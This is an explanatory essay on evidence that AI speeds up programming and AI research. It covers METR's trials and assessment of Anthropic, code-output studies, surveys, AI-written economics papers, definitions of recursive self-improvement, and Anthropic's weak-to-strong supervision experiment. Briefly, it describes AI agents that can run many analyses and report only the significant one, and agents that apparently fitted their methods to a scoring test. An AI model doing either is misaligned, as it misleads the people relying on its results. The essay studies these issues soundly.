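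METR considers even these figures unreliable, because some programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks its estimate is probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off.

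Timing the work had also become harder, because a programmer who works on something else while an AI agent runs can't easily say how long the first task took. METR has considered fixing the tasks in advance, paying more for shorter and stricter trials, and assigning AI use by person instead of by task. The last option would stop participants from withholding tasks, but even more people might decline to take part.

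### Counting what programmers produce

Records from ordinary work avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

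By the end, the average active programmer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise had other causes. The main estimate by He and colleagues, 1.46 times as many, compares each programmer's output with that person's own earlier output and allows for whatever affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They may be right, but the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

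The programmers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the company's total pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. In the formula, the company raised p by having AI do part of the checking as well.

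Programmers did not undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That count would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain, and He and colleagues could not measure what the added code achieved. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, the gain was 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where people worked on large, mature projects.

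Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of the work in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each one who took up AI with someone similarly active a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for people who adopted every kind of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

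| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

A 17-fold gain at the first stage shrinks to a 30 percent gain at the last, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above one they replace each other fairly easily. At 0.25, more code is of little use without more people to deal with it.

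Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, because a single release may now contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues also looked at app use. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, especially in Apple's and Chrome's stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

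### What eight times as much code is worth

The bottleneck formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding becomes faster, they may do more of it, for example by testing ideas that were not worth the effort before. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this could mean for Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The analysis is Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with it.

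Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let them produce twice as much of everything, code included. They could not have produced eight times as much code, so they must have changed the mix. Kwa's simplest model of this is

research output = √(code × other work)

In this model, researchers still spend half their time on coding and half on other work. They produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, so research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The bottleneck formula gives only 1.78 for the same eightfold increase in coding speed because it leaves out any benefit from writing more code per project.

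Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the estimated uplift stayed fairly stable. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures would imply that researchers code 23 times faster, spend only 17 percent of their time coding, and have an uplift of about 2.7. If code could replace other work almost perfectly, they would code nearly all the time at four times the old speed, and the uplift would be about 4. The estimate changes little because the amount of code people choose to write already reflects both how quickly they can write it and how useful they find it.

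All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by the middle estimate, 1.83, lowers the uplift to about 2.1. Nate Rush, who worked on that trial, told Kwa that after discounting wordy and nearly worthless code, there might be only about 2.5 times as much useful code as before, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain much of the rise in Anthropic's code per person from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, because AI was already writing most of the code during that period. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5.

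The GitHub results are a reason to lower the estimate. Under Kwa's square-root rule, a 17.3-fold rise in lines of code would produce a fourfold rise in output, but releases rose by only 30 percent. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate, the model could match Anthropic's eightfold rise only if Anthropic's staff coded some 270 times faster and spent under 2 percent of their time coding, which is hard to believe. Either research at Anthropic can make better use of extra code than ordinary software projects can, or much of the extra code is worth little, or both. The two elasticities describe somewhat different things, so this comparison is only a rough check. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and how long AI-written code is compared with human code that does the same job.

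### Asking the staff

Companies often simply ask people how much more they get done with AI, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

Suppose AI takes one hour to build a set of charts that would have taken twelve hours by hand. The task went twelve times faster, but if the charts were worth only two hours of the worker's time, nobody would have made them before, and the hour produced two hours' worth of value. The worker could honestly report either a twelvefold or a twofold gain. Averaging the speed gains on tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick will overstate how much AI increases the value of their work.

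METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects that its staff had its earlier trial in mind, in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If so, the answers partly reflect what people have read about AI's effects.

METR also criticised how Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence. Anthropic was using the survey to show that its AI was *not* yet doing too much, so such surveys can mislead by understating AI's effect as well as by overstating it.

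The largest self-reported figure comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took the figures from interviews and informal Slack polls.

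Under the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold gain for someone doing the same mix of work would require AI to take over at least 92 percent of the time the work used to take, and to do that part instantly. If people still spend a tenth of their old working time choosing experiments and judging results, the gain cannot exceed tenfold. They could exceed that limit by changing what they work on, but the figure would then depend on how much the new work is worth, as in Kwa's model. METR's estimate for the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is a different measure, is far smaller at 1.9-fold.

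The doubling between the two polls may be better evidence than the figure from either one. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out when we compare the answers. But the respondents or their enthusiasm may have changed between polls, so asking a fixed panel the same questions would be much more convincing than two informal polls.

### Automated economics papers

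Research outside the AI companies produces papers that outsiders can check. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, runs a project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), in which AI agents use public data to estimate the effects of government policies and write up the results. In one paper, the agents found that Switzerland's ban on second homes had substantially reduced investment in construction.

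Counting papers can overstate how much AI has sped up economics, because papers produced with AI can contain severe errors. Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner used an AI checker to examine 1,000 of them. It found errors in all of them and severe errors in 842, some bad enough to invalidate the main result. The Economist reported these figures in an article republished by Hindustan Times. For comparison, The Economist had the firm Refine check 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and one in ten contained a grave error.

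The two rates are not directly comparable, as The Economist says. Refine used several AI models and a human reviewer, and the journals had already rejected most of the weak papers, while nobody had screened the APE papers in this way. Someone would have to run the same check on early drafts by people to isolate the effect of AI authorship. Still, a reader who wants to rely on an APE paper has to do the checking a journal would normally do.

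The papers also tend to have weak ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 of them with 41 published papers by people, scoring each on its idea and its execution. Only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both, and the gap was mainly in the ideas. About 74 percent of the AI papers relied on one method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The project's agents look for policy changes that suit this method, so some of the sameness comes from how Yanagizawa-Drott's team set up the project and may be little evidence of what AI can do.

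In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) asked whether the agents do better where they have more existing research to draw on. An AI referee graded 981 AI-written APE papers and 41 papers by people. The AI papers scored higher in heavily studied fields, while the human papers scored about the same everywhere. If that pattern is general, AI will speed up work on familiar questions more than work on new ones. But the AI referee may be biased, and 41 papers is a small sample.

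How much faster research gets will depend largely on whether AI can also speed up the checking. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave several models four published theory papers, each with an error he had helped to find or correct. AI made it easier to test a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one. Toda warns that someone who only skims the transcripts might think the strongest model would have found the errors by itself.

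AI can even increase the amount of checking that results need. An agent can analyse the same data in hundreds of ways and report whichever version looks significant. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that guarding against this would take about 7,000 extra tests of a paper's result, compared with 50 for a human author.

AI's effect on the output of whole fields looks modest so far. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that a commercial detector finds AI-written text in roughly a quarter of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, but Goldsmith-Pinkham's earlier count found little sign of a boom in the number of economics papers. Submissions to the management journal Organization Science have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The journal's editors found that the writing had got worse, and they rejected most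 of these papers, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026).

Checking may yet get faster. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the originals, the error was about as often the human researchers' as the AI's. With better models, a larger share of the errors were in the human work.

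## Testing the claim that AI has sped up AI progress

Even if AI makes researchers much more productive, that doesn't establish the stronger claim that AI now advances faster than it would without AI's help. That claim requires evidence that progress has sped up and that AI is the reason. Test scores over time can establish the first, but the second requires an estimate of how fast a laboratory would be moving today if its staff had no AI, which nobody can observe. A company that has hired a thousand people may have sped up with little help from AI. An unchanged trend doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing, because if progress is getting harder, AI may be doing a great deal just to keep the pace steady.

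The most thorough attempt at both findings so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, training compute, headcount, internal surveys, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the company's best informed on this subject, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. The study therefore depended on the help of a few people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic turned down a few requests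 for data.

METR had reasons to doubt that it would find much of a speed-up. Research brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so a marked speed-up would probably need remarkable growth in some other input, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

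By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limit this claim to well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### The change in the test scores

The main public evidence is the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects the statistical uncertainty in one index, while METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based on everything its staff saw. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote a plainer version of the finding, that Anthropic appears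 to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR's estimate depends partly on three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic estimated 1.7 times in the document it published with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

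Adding unreleased models can distort the trend in the same way as a shorter wait before release, if the chart dates older models by their release and new ones by the end of training. A two-month difference would overstate the past year's pace by about a sixth, only a small part of a 1.9-fold speed-up.

METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. So the result doesn't depend on one odd model or test. But these checks are less useful for catching a weakness that most of the tests share. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, points out that most benchmarks were already too easy for that model, which made its score less certain. The notes add that few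 models and tests link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones.

The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other developers instead of with Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but was convinced.

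### Why METR rules out computing power

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than it did a year ago, but scores on an index like this tend to rise by a similar amount each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. If a company triples its compute every year, its scores should climb at a steady pace. For compute to speed up that climb, the company would have to start more than tripling it each year. METR saw the compute figures and found no such change that could explain the acceleration.

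This finding leaves two gaps. METR's statement covers only training compute, but laboratories also use chips for the smaller experiments in which researchers try out ideas. If Anthropic gave its researchers far more chips for experiments, progress could speed up for a reason other than AI's help. Compute can also grow in uneven steps while its average growth rate stays the same, and a large step soon after October 2025 would make the line steeper for a while.

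### How METR arrived at 80 percent

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR's public argument for this rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR ruled out compute, then considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the speed-up, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted.

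The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, since the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said that promising directions had come from people who "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff also reported early signs of Claude doing research by itself in several parts of the training process.

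The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The notes on Mythos Preview point out that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it. Most of the gains in models from late 2025 therefore came from work done with older tools. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If he was roughly right, AI cannot have caused most of a near-doubling that began in October 2025. Anthropic attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers.

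METR accepts much of this. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But its account requires AI to have become the main cause just as the earlier ones faded, with progress staying fast throughout. That may have happened, since Claude's part in the research grew a great deal during 2026, but it would be a coincidence, so the claim needs good evidence.

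### What an 80 percent share means

Suppose Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1 and its new rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds about 0.72, and other causes add 0.18. Even with these numbers fixed, there are at least three ways to answer the question of how much faster AI makes Anthropic.

Adding AI's part to the old rate gives 1.72 times that rate. But without AI, the other improvements would still have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.61, times as fast. This second figure is research acceleration in the strict sense, because it compares today's pace with and without AI. The causes may multiply instead of adding up, in which case AI's factor is 1.9 to the power 0.8, or about 1.67. The table applies the same three calculations to the ends of METR's interval.

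| Total speed-up | Old rate plus AI's part | Compared with today's rate without AI | If the causes multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.28 |

The two inputs also refer to different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80 percent is a guess about the acceleration today. METR's estimate for the current pace is about 2, which would make AI's addition 0.8 of the old rate. The old rate also included some help from AI, since researchers already used it a little in 2024 and 2025. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration. METR's main conclusion is only that AI is probably responsible for a majority of it. If the share were 51 percent, AI would add 0.46 of the old rate, and if it were 100 percent, 0.9.

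Credit is harder to divide when causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff and AI makes each person twice as productive, so output rises from 1 unit to 4. Either change alone would have added 1 unit. The third added unit exists only because both happened, and arithmetic alone cannot assign it to one of them. A claim that AI caused 80 percent of a speed-up therefore needs a rule for dividing such joint gains.

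### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR's conclusions do depend on redacted evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. Zvi adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing.

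Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Publication might not have settled the matter. According to uncutnews.ch, much of the hidden evidence fits several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

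Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, faulting its staff survey and objecting that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

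Anthropic's share sale gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But it had also promised to take extra precautions once AI sped up that progress enough, which gave it a reason to make its progress look slower.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The strongest objection Rodriguez has seen comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in scores. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5, which is 1.9 times as much. If 7.5 points came from a one-off jump, the remaining 21 are only 1.4 times the old yearly gain. Ord's own reading of the AECI scores also gives 1.4.

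Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic kept hidden, and that the scores were only the main part left visible. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This reply fairly answers the charge that METR misjudged the pace, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

Ord's reading still leaves some lasting speed-up after the jump, so he and Zvi agree that a jump alone can't explain the scores. Others could separate 1.4 from 1.9 only if Anthropic published each model's training compute, which would let them estimate how much of each gain came from a bigger run.

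A change of training method could have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for good answers. Companies have used this method heavily to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. Part of the measured speed-up could therefore come from comparing the new method with a mixture of old and new. Starting the baseline in February 2025 would test this but leave few models for the comparison.

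Future progress will provide another test. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Companies can raise that fraction quickly only while it is small. Anthropic's pace should drop when the fraction stops rising if reinforcement learning is the main cause of the speedup, but it need not drop if AI's help is the main cause.

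Anthropic may also have become better at training models for the easily graded tasks that AECI measures. New tests that the company could not have trained for would show whether the gains carry over, especially if they included long, messy work that people have to judge. The index can also understate progress. METR notes that Anthropic's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

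Of the rival explanations, a slow baseline has the most support in the public evidence. METR lists Anthropic's unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate of the acceleration might be too high. The smaller speed-up relative to other developers is also what we should expect if Anthropic had fallen behind. Tadepalli's check is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The next few releases should be more informative, because a company that is only catching up has to slow down once it has caught up.

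Extra staff could explain a faster pace only if Anthropic's headcount began to grow faster at about the time progress sped up, since the old trend already included steady growth. METR had records of headcount and of who contributed to which advances. Published monthly headcount totals would let outsiders check this at least roughly.

An experiment would measure AI's effect more directly than any of these comparisons. Anthropic could pick some of its smaller research projects at random, allow those teams to use only last year's models, and compare their results with those of other small projects given the same staff and chips. The trial would be expensive, and researchers might resist it, as METR's trouble with programmers who refused to work without AI suggests. It would also miss any benefit that appears only when the whole company works faster. But it would estimate AI's share without having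 to rule out every other cause.

### Public models and unreleased ones

In September, before METR's report, Naam argued from public models that the rate of progress had not kept climbing. The public ECI, which has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, supports his argument. Its growth had sped up earlier in 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. This suggests that a better training method raised the pace once, and that two more years of better AI have not clearly raised it again. If each new model substantially sped up work on the next, the index's growth should have kept accelerating, unless progress was becoming harder at about the same rate.

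The forecaster Peter Wildeford replies, in comments that Zvi quotes, that companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and that the acceleration shows up only when the unreleased models are counted. Public scores can't refute a claim about models the public hasn't seen. But companies also held models back in earlier years, so a fair comparison has to include those models too. METR included at least one, from 2022.

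Naam and METR could both be right, because the public index tracks the best model from any developer, while METR compared one company with its own past. If Anthropic started from behind, it could speed up without making the industry's frontier move any faster. But the two accounts imply different results for 2027. If Anthropic's doubled pace continues, the public index should rise well above its trend once the company releases models as strong as the three METR saw. If the index is still rising by 14 points a year at the end of 2027, Naam's reading will look much more plausible.

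### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. METR later worked through the company's private figures and got a speed-up of 1.97, Rodriguez reports. That figure is consistent with the public report's phrase "less than a factor of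 2", but few readers would have guessed it was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL.

Anthropic's September document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Later estimates were 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 times from METR. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models to the analysis, so these figures don't show that the pace rose from month to month.

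Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but describes its assessment as her colleagues' work. METR's central estimates don't clearly support her, because only acceleration caused by AI counts under the policy. At a total of 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would fall just short even if AI caused all of the acceleration. If AI caused 80 percent of it, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution to equal the old rate, and about 2.67 for AI to have doubled the pace Anthropic would otherwise have today. Both figures are within METR's interval, so she may well be right.

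Staff estimates can't settle whether AI has sped up AI progress. After Anthropic reported on Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised the company for not explaining how it converts individual uplift into overall progress. By Redwood's reading, a public model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that people would have to work about eight times as fast for progress to double. Anthropic's reasoning seemed to put that threshold nearer 40 times on its own staff survey. The 12-fold gain that staff reported in October is above the first threshold and far below the second.

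Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The second reason is a forecast, so the filing doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the pace by October. But the threshold is meant to trigger precautions, and a company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 would probably take them too late. McCandlish had promised a fuller analysis and new safety measures within weeks of METR's report, but in the filing Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

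## Testing the claim that AI builds its own successors

While Anthropic's threshold is about how fast its models improve, the claim that AI builds its own successors is about who does the work and especially who makes the decisions. People usually call this "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but they differ widely on how much human help the term allows.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

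In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) deliberately uses "RSI" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The term applies whether a system edits its own files or helps build an entirely new one, and even if the gains soon stop. By this definition, RSI is at least ten years old, since one of Ord's examples is a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks.

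Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, allows much less human work, defining RSI as AI that can improve itself "with little to no help from humans". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is stricter still and requires a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic added that it had not reached that point. Bostrom can see "first stirrings" of RSI without contradicting Anthropic because he uses the term more as Ord does.

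Zhang and colleagues instead ask what gets better. They use Roman Yampolskiy's scale, on which weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) raises a system's performance within a fixed method, while strong RSI raises its ability to improve itself. A program that searches through neural network designs is weak RSI because its search method stays the same. Zhang and colleagues find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

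The amount of human help an AI needs to build its successor does not determine whether that successor will help improve AI further. An AI could build a successor entirely by itself that wrote better prose but was no better at AI research, and the improvement would stop there. Engineers who use Claude to build a more helpful Claude have increased their capacity to improve AI, even if they made every important decision themselves.

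### From doing a task to running the laboratory

Anthropic compares the stages of autonomy to the stages of a career. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. For AI research, it helps to divide these stages more finely.

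| Stage | What AI does | Observation that would place a laboratory there |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a task | Writes code or prepares data to a person's specification | Staff accept most of the work without taking over |
| Running an experiment | Sets up, runs and measures an experiment that a person designed | The results hold when people repeat a random sample |
| Choosing the experiment | Decides what to try next towards a goal that a person set | With equal time and chips, its choices lead to results as good as the staff's |
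| Choosing the research question | Decides which problems deserve work and when to drop them | Projects it started improve new models as often as projects people started |
| Running a whole training programme | Plans, trains and tests a new model and decides when it is finished | A model better than the last one appears, and people supplied only money and chips |

A laboratory can be at several stages at once, because AI may run software experiments alone while people still plan the data. So Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic and OpenAI have used parts of this work to measure themselves.

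### Anthropic's 26 percent

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as the point where AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

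In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, which requires AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use by itself.

At level 4 a person still writes the prompt, whereas someone who leads a project in the ordinary sense usually has a say in what it is for. The level depends on how closely people direct a task, not how much it matters, so a long, routine repair and the design of a new training method could both count as led by Claude.

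Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. The ratings could be wrong in either direction. Agents leave a written trace of everything they do, but the records won't include a decision two researchers make over lunch about the direction of a project. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same work, with help from the staff who did it.

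Part of the rise may also come from a change in the mix of work. Suppose a laboratory does 100 tasks a month, of which AI leads 10. If those 10 come to take so little effort that staff ask for 30 of them, AI's share rises from 10 to 25 percent (30 of 120), although people still lead the same 90. But for the share to rise from 1 to 26 percent in this way, AI-led work would have to grow about 35-fold while the amount of other work stayed the same. That much growth in six months is hard to believe, so Claude has probably taken over work that people used to lead.

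### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the scale above, that covers the first two stages and perhaps some of the third.

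The same post reports how often the intern needed direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks and covers tasks shorter than the few days in the definition. OpenAI also found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. This is consistent with the company's claim, since it defines an intern as working under direction, but it doesn't fit the picture of a colleague who works alone for days and returns with the finished result.

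By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Five agents trying the same repair in parallel add five times the hours of one agent, but the company still gets only one repair.

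OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is only limited evidence that the agents do little planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. More informatively, the company says directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

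OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman set the dates for both targets in October 2025, and the company met the first by its own measurements. But OpenAI describes the automated researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could fully meet the 2028 target without achieving recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense.

### An experiment that agents designed

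The best evidence for the third stage is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score had a floor, set by how well the weak supervisor did alone, and a ceiling, set by how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Researchers can then express any method's result as

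share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 percent correct and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the actual gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with one another.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working ordinary hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, a tenth as many, so the comparison is a poor test of who is the better researcher per hour. That may not matter to a laboratory, which can start more agents within minutes but can't hire people that fast.

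Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role, but that role was large. People chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring it, so an agent could try an idea, see whether the score went up, and try another. Much of the difficulty of research is finding a measure worth improving, and here people gave the agents one. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, as one would expect if the agents had partly fitted their ideas to the test.

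Anthropic has also tested models' judgement on a smaller scale. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 percent. With 129 cases, chance could readily produce a difference almost as large as these 13 points.

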